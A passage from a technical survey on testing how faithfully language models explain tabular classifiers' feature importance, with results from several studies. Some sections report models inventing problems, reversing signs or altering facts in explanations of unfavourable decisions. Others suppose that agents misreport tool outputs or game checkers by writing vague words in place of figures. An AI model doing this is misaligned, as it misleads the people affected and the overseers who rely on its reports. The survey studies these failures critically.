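| Sign agreement | 0.75 | 0.38 | 1 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.60 | 0 | 1 |
| Log-odds change, noise on top two | 1.12 | 1.25 | 1.80 |
| Log-odds change, noise on bottom two | 1.50 | 1.25 | 0.50 |

Only the signs and the rank agreement are better than chance. The rank agreement depends on a single feature, and a random ranking agrees at least as well 42 per cent of the time.

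OpenXAI includes a random explainer for this reason. On HELOC, a table of home-equity credit line applications with 23 features, the random explainer's rank agreement was 0.046, close to the 1/23 that the formula predicts.

If a language model has seen the classifier's outputs, its scores should also be compared with a tougher baseline, the scores the same model gives when it sees only the feature names. If both sets match the classifier equally well, seeing the outputs did not improve the scores.

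### Tests with known answers

An analyst should first check that the test can distinguish good scores from bad ones. The easiest way is to use a classifier whose workings are already clear. OpenXAI, for example, treats the coefficients of logistic regressions as the correct scores. A scoring method that fails on a linear model is unlikely to do better on a complicated one, although passing doesn't show that it will work on models with nonlinear effects and interactions.

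Researchers can also generate outcomes from weights they choose, train a classifier on them and check whether the explanation recovers the weights. Agarwal and colleagues explain how correlated features can make this test misleading. Suppose the outcomes depend only on features A and B, but A is correlated with C and B with D. A classifier can then predict accurately from C and D. If it does, the test marks an explanation that names C and D as wrong, even though that explanation describes the classifier correctly.

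They solve this with a generator that makes well-separated clusters of rows with independent features. Each cluster has its own influential features and weights. They proved that the most accurate model for such data must follow the planted answer. A less accurate model might not, so it is safer to plant the weights in the classifier itself, as in the loan equation.

When a language model writes the scores, the planted weights should sometimes contradict what the feature names suggest. Assigning the weights 1.5, −1.0, 0.5 and 0 to the four loan features in every possible order would give 24 classifiers. Any ranking based only on the names would be the same for all 24, so its average τ would be exactly zero. An average clearly above zero would show that the scores contain information about the classifier.

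In a randomisation check, the analyst replaces the classifier with a broken one, for example by retraining it on shuffled outcomes or giving it random weights, and asks for new scores. If the scores stay the same, they don't describe the classifier. Names-only scores always fail this check. Output-based scores could fail too, if the language model ignores the examples in the prompt and relies on the column names. Because a language model's answers vary between runs, the analyst should compare the change in scores with the difference between two runs on the same classifier.

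People sometimes mistake stability for faithfulness. Bodria and colleagues describe a stability measure that checks whether similar rows get similar explanations. A names-only score is identical for every row, so it is perfectly stable by this measure even when it is completely wrong.

### How sure the result is

A table with four columns can't provide strong evidence about a ranking. There are only 24 possible orders, so a random ranking matches the classifier perfectly about 4 per cent of the time. For random rankings of *n* features without ties, the standard deviation of τ is

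√(2(2*n* + 5) / (9*n*(*n* − 1)))

When two rankings are unrelated, Kendall's τ has a standard deviation of 0.49 for four features, 0.32 for seven and 0.16 for twenty. As a rough guide, τ should be at least twice its standard deviation before it is treated as evidence of agreement, or about 0.32 for twenty features.

Adding rows does not solve this problem for a global score, because every row tests the same ranking. It does help with local scores. OpenXAI averages its agreement measures over 1,000 test rows, and their standard errors are about 0.01 or less. But these errors only cover variation from the choice of rows. The language model might give different scores if asked again, and the classifier might rely on different features if retrained. A careful report gives the variation from each source separately.

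### When the references disagree

Unlike in the cases so far, the reference for most classifiers is open to dispute. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, and 21 had often seen explanation methods disagree about the same prediction.

Krishna and colleagues then measured how common this disagreement is. They applied six methods, including LIME and SHAP, to four types of classifier trained on COMPAS, a table with seven features describing criminal defendants, and on the German credit table, which has twenty features. For the neural network on COMPAS, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave negatively correlated rankings for some defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on the German credit table, and it was at least as strong for neural networks as for logistic regressions.

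They also showed people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86 per cent of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to choose.

Some of this disagreement is harmless, because the methods measure different things and can both be right. In the loan example, an applicant with average utilisation gets a SHAP value of zero for it, since utilisation doesn't move their prediction away from the average. LIME gives utilisation the largest score, since changing it would move the prediction the most.

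OpenXAI's low scores for SHAP mainly show that SHAP measures something different from what feature agreement and PGI test. For the logistic regression on HELOC, feature agreement with the coefficients was 0.91 for LIME, 0.20 for SHAP and 0.15 for random scores. PGI was 0.076 for LIME, 0.045 for SHAP and 0.039 for random scores. For a linear model, a SHAP value is the weight times the feature's distance from its mean, so it shouldn't match the weight alone. PGI adds noise to a row, so it also tests sensitivity to change. Methods that multiply slopes by input values did about as badly as SHAP.

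Integrated Gradients averages the classifier's slope along a path from a baseline row to the row in question. It has agreed with different methods in different tests. In Krishna and colleagues' tests, its results were close to slope times input and far from the plain slope. In OpenXAI's logistic regressions, it matched the plain slope. The difference probably comes from a software setting, because *In-Context Explainers*, which follows OpenXAI's defaults, lists the multiplication by the input as switched off.

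**Background data.** SHAP compares a row with a background. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists several common choices, including a row of zeros, the average row and samples from the training data. For an applicant whose utilisation is half a standard deviation below average, the SHAP value for utilisation is 1.5 × (−0.5) = −0.75 when the background is all applicants. If the analyst instead uses only approved applicants, and their average utilisation is one standard deviation below the overall mean, the value becomes 1.5 × (−0.5 + 1.0) = +0.75, so the sign changes even though the classifier and the applicant are the same.

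**Correlated features.** SHAP scores also depend on how values are chosen for the features that haven't been revealed. Marginal SHAP draws these values from the background data regardless of the revealed features. Conditional SHAP draws them from rows with similar values for the revealed features. Sarpong and Commey note that the two methods agree only when the features are independent.

Suppose that people with longer careers earn more, so that someone one standard deviation above average in employment length has, on average, an income 0.6 above the mean. Take an applicant who is one standard deviation above average on both. Marginal SHAP gives −1.0 to income and 0 to employment length. Conditional SHAP handles the two orders as follows:

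- If it reveals income first, the log-odds change by −1.0, and employment length then adds nothing.
- If it reveals employment length first, the log-odds change by −0.6, because a long career suggests a high income. Income then adds the remaining −0.4.

The averages are −0.7 for income and −0.3 for employment length. The language model's negative score for employment length now has the right sign, although the classifier still multiplies that column by zero. Marginal SHAP seems the better reference for testing whether a score matches the classifier, because it assigns zero to columns the classifier ignores.

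**Unrealistic rows.** Marginal SHAP runs the classifier on combinations of values that may never occur. PGI does the same when it adds noise to one column at a time. If income doubles while debt and debt ratio stay fixed, the three values are inconsistent. If home ownership is stored as 0 or 1, noise produces meaningless values such as 1.1. The classifier was not trained on such rows, so its output for them may be a poor guide to how it treats real people. Small changes and swaps between similar real rows reduce the problem.

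**Redundant columns.** In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) found that retraining a classifier with a different random seed gave unstable SHAP rankings in 68 per cent of 77 public datasets. They also proved that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete all at once when features are collinear, and checked the proof in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics.

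Suppose income and debt ratio carry much the same information, so that some retrained classifiers rely more on income and others more on debt ratio. A faithful ranking must put first whichever feature the classifier relies on more, so its order changes between classifiers and it is not stable. A ranking can avoid this conflict only by leaving the two features tied, which makes it incomplete. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging SHAP values over at least 25 retrained classifiers and reporting ties.

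Their average is useful for learning about the data, but it doesn't describe any single classifier. It makes more sense to test a language model's scores against only the classifier in question and to treat redundant columns as a group. Otherwise the test penalises the language model for failing to predict which of two near-identical columns the classifier happened to rely on.

To reduce this disagreement, *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) makes agreement between explanation methods part of a classifier's training objective. This may produce classifiers that are easier to explain, but it can't help with a classifier that is already in use, and two methods can agree while both are wrong. A test is more informative if it uses two references and reports how well they match each other. If SHAP and LIME have a τ of only 0.5 with each other on some classifier, a language model whose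 scores reach 0.5 with SHAP matches SHAP about as well as LIME does.

### Impossibility results

A more serious objection is that some reference scores may be unable to show how a classifier behaves, even when the analyst computes them perfectly. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* for methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the prediction minus the average prediction. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of one-feature functions, it scores each feature as if that feature's function were the whole model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

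The theorem concerns questions about what happens near a given row, such as whether a higher utilisation would raise this applicant's risk. Someone tries to answer from the score alone. Their sensitivity is the share of "yes" cases they get right, and their specificity is the share of "no" cases they get right, both measured on the least favourable classifiers. For any way of reading the score,

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

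Someone who tosses a coin also gets 1.

Suppose a classifier uses only one feature, utilisation. It gives an applicant log-odds of 0, and gives higher log-odds to anyone with slightly higher utilisation. By completeness, the applicant's score for utilisation is 0 minus the classifier's average output, so an average of −1 gives a score of +1, and an average of +1 gives a score of −1. The average depends on how the classifier treats people very different from this applicant, and that can change freely without affecting how it treats people similar to them. Any score is therefore compatible with any local behaviour.

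The proof applies to classes of models, such as neural networks, that are flexible enough to behave one way near the row and another way elsewhere. It does not apply to linear models. In the loan example, an applicant with below-average utilisation gets a negative SHAP value for that feature, even though more utilisation would raise their risk. But anyone who knows the classifier is linear can recover the weight of 1.5 by dividing the SHAP value by the difference between the applicant's utilisation and the mean.

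Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments to test whether ordinary classifiers cause trouble, since a theorem about the least favourable ones doesn't show this. They trained ten small neural networks on each of five tables, including one on credit approval. For each of 20 test rows and each numerical feature, they moved the feature up and down by as much as 10 per cent of its range and recorded which direction gave the higher output. They then tried to predict that direction from the scores. Predictions from SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all cases. LIME and plain slopes sometimes did much better on tables, but often didn't.

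In *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022) call an explanation method consistent if rows with the same explanation get the same prediction, and prove that SHAP is perfectly consistent while LIME is not. This result and the one above are both correct, although they seem to conflict. SHAP values add up to the prediction minus a constant, so anyone who has them can work out the prediction. But people who ask for an explanation usually have the prediction already and want to know what would change it.

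Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, build this requirement into their definition. They start with all the classifiers that a user considers possible and keep those that give the observed prediction. An explanation is informative if it narrows down how the remaining classifiers could treat other rows. They proved that SHAP is informative for shallow decision trees but not for trees of unlimited size. Slopes are informative if the function is known to be smooth and to change slowly, but not for differentiable functions in general. The impossibility results are therefore less of a concern for tables, where shallow trees and nearly linear models often work well. A SHAP value should still come with some evidence of how simple the classifier is.

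Gajewski and colleagues tried to design a better score. Their method, VARSHAP, keeps SHAP's averaging over orders but applies it to the variance of the output. It adds noise around the row and scores each feature by how much fixing it reduces that variance. It uses only nearby rows, so changes to the classifier far from the row don't affect the scores. The scores add up to a variance rather than to the prediction, so the method isn't complete in the sense of the theorem. They also have no sign. For the loan classifier with unit noise, the scores are the squared weights, 2.25, 1.0, 0.25 and 0, which rank the features correctly but don't show that income lowers the risk.

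*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scoring features one at a time fails even for very simple functions if they contain a single group of correlated features, and that scoring whole groups can succeed. For tables, this is another reason to combine redundant columns before comparing rankings.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then testing the classifier for it directly. To find out whether utilisation matters for this applicant, one can change its value many times and record the outputs. Bilodeau and colleagues also calculate how many runs of the model are needed to check whether 5 per cent changes in ten features can move the output by more than 1 per cent. If the output can't change faster than a known rate, about 20,000 runs detect over 90 per cent of the cases where such changes can, with no false alarms. A typical tabular classifier can complete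 that many runs quickly. The recorded outputs can then be used to test a language model's claim about utilisation without SHAP or LIME.

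## Asking a language model to explain a separate classifier

An analyst can use a classifier's recorded inputs and outputs to test a language model's scores. The analyst can also put these records in the prompt to get an output-based score, so that the language model has some evidence about the classifier before it answers.

### Three kinds of prompt

*In-Context Explainers* tests three ways of building such a prompt.

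The plain prompt showed the language model how the classifier treats rows similar to the one being explained. The researchers made 10,000 copies of the row, added a little random noise to every feature, and ran the classifier on all of them. They kept the 16 copies on which the classifier was most confident, aiming for equal numbers from each class. Each line of the prompt gave the change in every feature and the change in the predicted class. The prompt then told the language model to think about the question before listing the most important features in order.

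The guided prompt adds a scoring method to the same 16 lines. The language model must take the features one at a time, rate each feature's influence on the output from 0 to 100, treat positive and negative correlations equally, and insert the feature into a running ranking.

The imitation prompt lists ordinary rows instead of noisy copies. Each row has the classifier's output and a feature ranking from another method, such as LIME or SHAP, except the last, which has only the output. The language model fills in the missing ranking.

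All three prompts replace the feature names with letters, such as A to F for a table with six features, so the language model can't use what it learned in training about income or debt. Any success beyond chance has to come from the examples. In one reply about a table of blood donors, GPT-4 wrote that the output tended to be 0 when A rose and 1 when A fell, that C showed the opposite pattern, and that B and D showed no clear pattern. It ranked the features A, C, B, D, which matched the classifier's coefficients.

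### How well GPT-4 did

The researchers used five tables and three classifiers: a logistic regression and neural networks with three and six layers. GPT-4 wrote most of the explanations, and the researchers also tried GPT-3.5 and a January 2024 preview of GPT-4. Results from these models are weak evidence of what current ones can do.

This table gives the rank agreement with the logistic regression's coefficients on four of the datasets, averaged over the top one, two and three features.

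| Dataset | GPT-4, guided prompt | LIME | SHAP | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood donors | 0.742 | 1.000 | 0.556 | 0.232 |
| Reoffending | 0.275 | 1.000 | 0.217 | 0.127 |
| Credit | 0.594 | 0.985 | 0.161 | 0.095 |
| Adult (census) | 0.622 | 0.953 | 0.150 | 0.053 |

LIME recovered the coefficients' order almost perfectly, and so did plain gradients, which measure how steeply the classifier's output changes with each feature. GPT-4 did much better than chance but much worse than LIME or gradients. It beat SHAP, but that means little because SHAP values aren't meant to match the coefficients.

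With the guided prompt, feature agreement, which ignores order within the top few features, was 0.65 to 0.88. On average, the guided prompt raised feature agreement by 7 per cent and rank agreement by 16 per cent over the plain prompt.

The reoffending table shows why one measure isn't enough. The plain prompt identified the single most important feature 1 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for random choice. The researchers explain that several features were about equally important and that GPT-4 defaulted to alphabetical order. But because those features were about equally important, picking the wrong one did little harm. Adding noise to the guided prompt's top features moved the logistic regression's output by 0.103 on average, almost as much as the 0.106 for LIME's.

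PGI measures how much a classifier's output changes when noise is added to the top-ranked features. On the neural networks, GPT-4 with the guided prompt reached 90 to 98 per cent of LIME's PGI. On the blood donor table, a random ranking scored 0.090, GPT-4 0.104 and LIME 0.116, so GPT-4 was only about halfway between chance and LIME. On the reoffending and credit tables, it closed more than 90 per cent of the gap between chance and LIME. The paper's claim that GPT-4 is on a par with the best explanation methods is reasonable for those two results but wrong for the logistic regression.

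### What 16 examples can show

LIME had a large advantage in these comparisons because it used 1,000 noisy copies and the classifier's probabilities, while GPT-4 got 16 copies and only the predicted classes. A fair comparison would give LIME the same 16 copies. The researchers came close by running LIME with 16 copies of its own, and they report that their prompts beat this version of LIME on the neural network.

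However, LIME draws its copies at random, whereas GPT-4 got the most confident 16 out of 10,000, and this selection gives away much of the answer. Take an applicant right at the cut-off of the invented loan classifier, and add noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each feature. The most confident copies are the ones where the noise happened to push the log-odds furthest. Among copies whose log-odds rose by 0.65, which is near the top of 10,000, the average change in a feature is

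average change = weight × 0.65 / (sum of squared weights)

The squared weights add up to 3.5, so the average changes are +0.28 for utilisation, −0.19 for income, +0.09 for debt ratio and 0 for employment length, in proportion to the weights. Averaging each column over such copies will probably give the right ranking without a language model.

GPT-4 sometimes used this clue. In one reply about the Adult table, it picked the features with the largest changes and got four of the top five right. It also wrote that permutation importance or SHAP would be more accurate.

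The predicted classes can be almost useless. If the loan classifier gives an applicant a 73 per cent chance of default, noise this small will practically never bring the estimate below 50 per cent, so all 16 outputs will be the same. Probabilities would be far more informative, because an analyst could convert them to log-odds and normally solve for the classifier's four weights and its constant from five rows.

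Adding examples to the prompt made GPT-4's rankings less faithful and more of its replies unusable, whereas LIME becomes more accurate as the number of copies grows. The method also didn't save any computing. Choosing the examples took 10,000 runs of the classifier, and GPT-4 then needed about 15 seconds per explanation, compared with about a hundredth of a second for LIME.

GPT-4 did better with the imitation prompt, and with only four examples its rankings were usually about as faithful as those of the method it was imitating. But the logistic regression results don't show that GPT-4 had learned the method, because gradients rank a logistic regression's features in the same order for every row, and GPT-4 only had to copy that ranking from the examples. Even then, its rank agreement on the Adult table was 0.80, when perfect copying would have given almost 1. SHAP rankings vary from row to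 row, so they would test imitation better, but the researchers compared GPT-4's answers with the coefficients, not with SHAP's ranking for the same row. The similarly low scores on the credit table, 0.07 for GPT-4 and 0.09 for SHAP, therefore don't show that the two rankings agreed.

### Newer models on loan data

The loan study by Geng and colleagues is a useful follow-up with newer models, but it isn't a replication: they kept the real feature names and showed no noisy copies. In each prompt, they gave the language model one applicant's 24 features and the classifier's estimated probability of default, and asked for the four features that contributed most to that estimate. A second version added two worked examples, the applicants with the highest and lowest estimated risk, each with the correct top four features.

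The table shows what share of the correct top four features the language models named. Random choice would get 4/24, or 0.167. Besides the logistic regression, the researchers used XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, and explained it with SHAP.

| Language model | Logistic regression, no examples | Logistic regression, two examples | XGBoost, no examples | XGBoost, two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
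| GPT-4-turbo | 0.199 | 0.515 | 0.214 | 0.383 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.064 | 0.415 | 0.233 | 0.321 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.067 | 0.182 | 0.102 | 0.204 |

Without examples, Claude and Gemini did worse than chance on the logistic regression. A model that ignored the feature names would average about 0.167, so their background knowledge of lending must have led them to the wrong columns. One correct ranking in the paper shows how this can happen. It starts with the applicant's highest and lowest credit scores, which are practically the same column because they differ by four points in every example the paper gives. Revolving utilisation is 16th and the interest rate 17th, though most people who know about lending would put them near the top.

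The two examples helped a lot with the logistic regression and less with XGBoost. Geng and colleagues suggest this is because the features behind XGBoost's predictions vary more from one applicant to the next. It isn't clear how much the language models learned about either classifier, because repeating the features named in the examples would also have raised their scores. Finding out would require scoring a baseline that only repeats those features.

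### Letting the language model run the experiments

In the work described so far, researchers chose what the language model saw. The language model could also choose how to change the input, run the classifier and analyze the results. *Understanding Transformer-Based Classifications of Medical Text Using a Large Language Model* (2026) tests this with GPT-4o, on a classifier that takes text rather than tables and predicts whether a medical study used rigorous methods.

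GPT-4o could call a function that hid any set of tokens (words or parts of words) and returned the classifier's new output. GPT-4o first hid each token on its own. Then, in each of ten rounds, it chose 10 to 30 new combinations to hide, based on earlier results. Finally, it gave every token a signed importance score, 20 tokens at a time.

The researchers tested the scores on 200 texts by hiding tokens in order of claimed importance and measuring how far the classifier's probability moved in the claimed direction. The average movement was 0.222 for SHAP and 0.225 for Integrated Gradients. For GPT-4o it was 0.029 when the prompt included the tokens and 0.025 when it gave only their positions. GPT-4o's scores were almost uncorrelated with those of the other two methods. Hiding the tokens it scored negatively moved the output the wrong way on average, but reversing all the signs made the results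 worse.

A lack of data doesn't explain this. SHAP needed only 86 changed inputs for a text of 512 tokens, while GPT-4o had one for every token plus 100 to 300 combinations. In almost every case, GPT-4o also defined importance sensibly, as the change in the predicted probability. It already had the numbers to compute a simple score for each token by subtracting the probability with that token hidden from the original probability.

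The model probably failed because it had to find and subtract hundreds of numbers in a very long prompt. The researchers attribute the failure to an inherent limitation in how language models reason, but that conclusion is too broad to draw from one older model that could not run code. The same task would be easier on a table, since the texts averaged about 400 tokens and most of the tables discussed here have fewer than 30 columns.

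An agent that can write and run code doesn't have this problem. It could run the loan classifier on one applicant, run it again with each of the four features raised in turn by one standard deviation, and convert the five probabilities to log-odds. The differences from the first run are 1.5, −1.0, 0.5 and 0, which are the classifier's weights. A classifier with interactions needs more runs, but a script can do those too.

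The agent could also call SHAP directly. The score is then a SHAP value, and the language model can introduce errors only when setting up the calculation or reporting the result. In the set-up, a different choice of background data can reverse the sign of a SHAP value. Anyone using such an agent should therefore keep the code and its raw output as well as the final answer.

*An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) describes some earlier systems of this type. TalkToModel lets people ask follow-up questions about an explanation, and MAINLE divides the work of producing a written explanation among four agents. According to the paper, most such systems were built around a single language model, and people judged the explanations only after they were finished. This leaves open how often agents misreport what their tools return.

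### Letting SHAP compute the numbers

A more cautious approach is to compute the SHAP values with ordinary software and use the language model only to put them into words. A SHAP value of +0.135 is of little use to a refused applicant, and the EU's AI Act gives people affected by high-risk decisions a right to a clear explanation.

Language models can copy a ranking almost perfectly. Geng and colleagues gave three models a ranked list of features and told them to return it unchanged. The only mistake in 3,000 replies was in a column name, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed "Past 2 Years" to "Past 2 Months".

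Writing sentences about the ranking is harder. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) had five language models explain unfavourable decisions about 400 people from four public datasets on credit, employment and education. Each prompt gave the person's details, typical values among accepted people, and the three features with the largest SHAP values. They then checked whether each explanation gave the correct value and direction of influence for each feature, and the correct order of importance.

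| Language model | Values correct (%) | Signs correct (%) | Ranks correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9 | 98.6 | 92.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8 | 94.4 | 90.6 |
| Mistral Large | 95.0 | 89.7 | 80.5 |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9 | 76.2 | 72.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5 | 71.2 | 72.5 |

These percentages overstate how well the two smallest models did on signs. In 86 per cent of all sign errors, the model presented a feature that had helped the person as a reason for the bad decision. These two models made this error on more than half of the helpful features, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made it on 3 per cent. These figures imply that roughly 40 per cent of the features were helpful, so a model that presented every feature as harmful would get about 60 per cent of the signs right, not far below the 71 and 76 per cent in the table.

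Van den Bulck and colleagues call these errors plausible falsehoods. Some come from the model's background knowledge. In the employment data, having one to five years of experience always counted in the person's favour. The prompt gave the correct sign, but GPT-4o mini reversed it in 37 of 39 cases, following what the feature name suggested and writing that longer experience goes with "stability and commitment".

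Other errors come from the need to justify the decision. The classifier flagged anyone with more than a 10 per cent risk of failing, so for a third of the students, all three top features counted in their favour. Two of the language models then invented problems, telling students who had never failed a class that they had "faced challenges in the past". GPT-4o mini sometimes changed the facts. It told employees with outside job offers that they had received few, and suggested that this might show a lack of confidence in their current job.

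In the employment data, GPT-4o mini got the sign of the most important feature right for 37 per cent of women and 70 per cent of men. The gap arose because the experience column caused the error, and more women than men had one to five years of experience. Removing gender from the prompt therefore wouldn't fix it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 made too few mistakes for such gaps to appear.

### Checking the text against the numbers

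Claims about values, signs and ranks are easy to check, because the correct answers are in the SHAP table. *How good is my story?* (2024) uses a second language model to read the finished text and extract the claims about each feature. An ordinary program then compares those claims with the table.

Suppose a loan applicant has SHAP values of +1.5 for utilisation, −0.8 for income and −0.2 for debt ratio. The applicant reads in the text that utilisation counted most against them, followed by their debt ratio, and that their income helped. In the extracted claims, debt ratio is second with a positive sign and income is third with a negative one. The program finds a wrong sign for debt ratio and wrong ranks for both debt ratio and income, because swapping two features in the order always produces two rank errors.

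He and Martens sent these errors back to the language model for correction. They started with 100 explanations of random forest classifiers on five tables, deliberately choosing the worst of four batches. At the first check, 30 contained at least one error. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then received short messages naming the feature and the type of error. After one revision, 6 explanations still had errors, and after two, 3 did. Messages that also explained how to fix each error worked less well, leaving 8 or 9 faulty explanations. Adding an agent to improve the flow of the text lowered the rank accuracy on four of the five tables, so style edits should come before the final check.

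The checker makes mistakes too. Van den Bulck and colleagues checked 100 extractions against the texts by hand and found errors in 6. A checker with that error rate can't reliably distinguish 3 faulty texts in 100 from 6. He and Martens had the same model extract the claims and revise the text, so a revision could pass because the model misread its own wording. They note that its mistakes are usually false alarms and rarely missed errors. They also had five different models extract the claims and vote, which improved the results for four of the five models they tested.

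If a text gives no figure for a feature, He and Martens count the feature's value as correct, and Van den Bulck and colleagues leave it out of the calculation. A language model could therefore improve its score by writing "many" instead of a number. Requiring the exact value for each feature prevents this, and software can insert the values directly.

A table of SHAP values cannot confirm the reasons that language models add, such as that a short time in a job suggests a lack of commitment. *How good is my story?* tried scoring such claims by perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model. In a pilot, He and Martens tried the same measure but dropped it because the scores hardly differed between the original and revised texts. A good score would show only that a reason sounds plausible, not that it is faithful to the classifier. It is safest to leave the reasons out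 or clearly mark them as general background that did not come from the classifier.

An explanation can also match the SHAP table exactly and still mislead people about what would happen if they changed something. Before sending a letter that advises someone to reduce their credit utilisation, the lender should lower that value in the application and run the classifier again.

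## Asking a language model which features it uses itself

A lender can also skip the separate classifier and ask a language model for each applicant's probability of default, without training it on past loans. The language model has no short list of coefficients to read, so the obvious shortcut is to ask it to score how much each feature matters to its predictions, then check those scores against the predictions themselves.

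### Measuring what the language model relies on

Two 2025 studies by the same team asked language models which features they used to classify rows of financial tables. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on LendingClub loans. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* tested four open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters on three tables. These cover Polish companies, 3.9 per cent of which went bankrupt; loans, about 80 per cent of which were repaid; and finance workers in Hong Kong, 2.1 per cent of whom did not have their licences renewed the following month.

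In both studies, the prompt lists the feature names and values for one row and asks for a probability. The researchers then computed SHAP values for 250 rows per table. They used five typical rows as the background and four random orders of revealing the features, instead of every possible order. With 21 features, each order has 22 steps, and each step needs a run with each of the five background rows:

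runs per row ≈ 4 × (21 + 1) × 5 = 440

For 250 rows this comes to 110,000 runs per table and model, and about 1.3 million for the whole second study. The true number may be nearly twice as high, because SHAP software usually goes through each order forwards and then backwards, and the researchers counted about 42 steps per order in their rule for choosing the number of orders.

A lender that wants to know about only one applicant needs far fewer runs. Changing each of the 21 features in turn takes 22 runs, including one for the unchanged application.

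In *TabSHAP*, Chaudhary, Agarwal and Alladi (2026) measure how much a model relies on each feature by leaving features out of the prompt. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on the Adult census table and a table of heart disease patients, writing each row as a string of fields such as "age:50". A language model can read a shorter prompt, so the removed fields don't need filler values. The method always removes a whole field, because deleting part of a number would change its value.

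Chaudhary and colleagues take the class probabilities from the model's internal scores for the next word instead of asking it to write a number. They do this for up to 800 combinations of fields per row. They compare each result with the probabilities for the complete row using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are:

similarity = 1 − divergence / ln 2

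A field's score is the average similarity over the combinations that include it, minus the average over those that don't. Suppose leaving out income moves an applicant's estimated risk from 50 per cent to either 70 or 30 per cent. The similarity is 0.97 in both cases, so the score can't be used to tell whether income raises or lowers the risk. The method also shifts the scores so that the lowest is always zero, so the classifier may still use a field that scores zero.

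When the researchers removed fields in order of their TabSHAP scores, the model's confidence in its original prediction fell faster than with a random order or with the SHAP ranking of an XGBoost classifier. This test is fairly easy to pass because the scores themselves come from removing fields and the XGBoost ranking describes a different model. The two rankings had a rank correlation of about 0.65 on the Adult dataset. The language model relied more on occupation and education, and XGBoost more on weekly working hours. TabSHAP is a promising reference for testing self-reports, but it needs more testing because it has been tried on only one model and two tables.

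### Stated and measured directions

*Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* compares SHAP values with the language models' own statements. The researchers used a separate prompt for each feature to ask whether its impact was positive, neutral or negative. In a second version, they also asked for a brief explanation. They then correlated each feature's values with its SHAP values to measure the direction of its impact, counting correlations above 0.1 as positive, those below −0.1 as negative and the rest as neutral. They used only numerical columns, which left 12 to 20 features per table.

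The table shows the percentage of features whose stated and measured directions matched, first without and then with an explanation. Random guessing would get 33 per cent.

| Language model | Bankruptcy (20 features) | Loans (12 features) | Licences (15 features) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 50 → 65 | 67 → 67 | 33 → 40 | 50 → 57 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 35 → 30 | 42 → 58 | 60 → 53 | 46 → 47 |
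| Mistral-7B | 35 → 20 | 25 → 58 | 27 → 33 | 29 → 37 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15 → 30 | 33 → 25 | 27 → 33 | 25 → 29 |

Even with explanations, only Gemma got more than half right on average, and Qwen did worse than chance. Mismatches were common even among each model's three most important features. The researchers conclude that language models without task training can't identify a feature's impact on classification.

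That conclusion is stronger than the prompt supports. The prompt is about the task, not the language model's own predictions, so the answer is a names-only score. The study shows that the models' general knowledge about a feature often doesn't match how they predict, but it doesn't show that they misdescribe themselves.

The word "positive" is also ambiguous. In the bankruptcy task, the positive class is going bankrupt, so the expected answer for profit is "negative". A language model could easily answer "positive" because profits are good for a company, or because they are useful for the classification. Without explanations, Qwen matched only 3 of the 20 bankruptcy features. Random guessing would do this badly or worse about 6 per cent of the time, and misreading the question would explain the result well. A clearer prompt would ask whether a higher value raised or lowered the model's estimate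 for a particular company.

The cut-off at 0.1 causes other problems. In the invented loan classifier, the SHAP value for debt ratio is 0.5 times the debt ratio, so the two have a correlation of 1, and they still would if the weight were 0.001. The test would then count a language model as wrong for calling the feature neutral, although that answer would be right for practical purposes. A feature like blood pressure, which is dangerous at both extremes, can have a correlation near zero and count as neutral however much the classifier relies on it. With 250 rows, a feature with no trend falls outside the neutral band about 11 per cent of the time.

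The small number of features makes individual results unreliable. Asking for an explanation raised Mistral's score on the loan table from 3 of 12 features to 7 of 12, but random guessing gets at least 7 about 7 per cent of the time. The researchers call the benefit of explanations consistent, but agreement rose in only seven of the twelve combinations of model and table, fell in four and stayed the same in one. Across all features, matches rose from 69 to 78 out of 188, or from 37 to 41 per cent.

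These language models were also poor classifiers. Their average AUROC over the three tables was between 0.53 and 0.64, and on the licence table Llama and Qwen scored about 0.44, worse than chance. Llama still had its best agreement on that table, so a description can match a classifier that predicts badly. But predictions this weak may not follow any stable rule that a description could capture.

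*Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* looks closely at only two features. In the answers from all three language models, a high debt-to-income ratio makes repayment less likely. The SHAP values mostly matched this, but Gemma's turned positive at high ratios. Gemma's answer was incomplete rather than simply false, because one word can't describe an effect that changes direction. For the loan's sub-grade, the stated and measured directions matched in all three models.

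### Grade and sub-grade

Importance rankings are harder to compare than directions when columns overlap. LendingClub's grade (A to G) and sub-grade (A1 to G5) are an example. These are the mean absolute SHAP values from the same study:

| Model | Grade | Sub-grade | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 0.013 | 0.062 | 0.075 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.079 | 0.046 | 0.125 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.065 | 0.038 | 0.103 |
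| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.025 | 0.004 | 0.029 |

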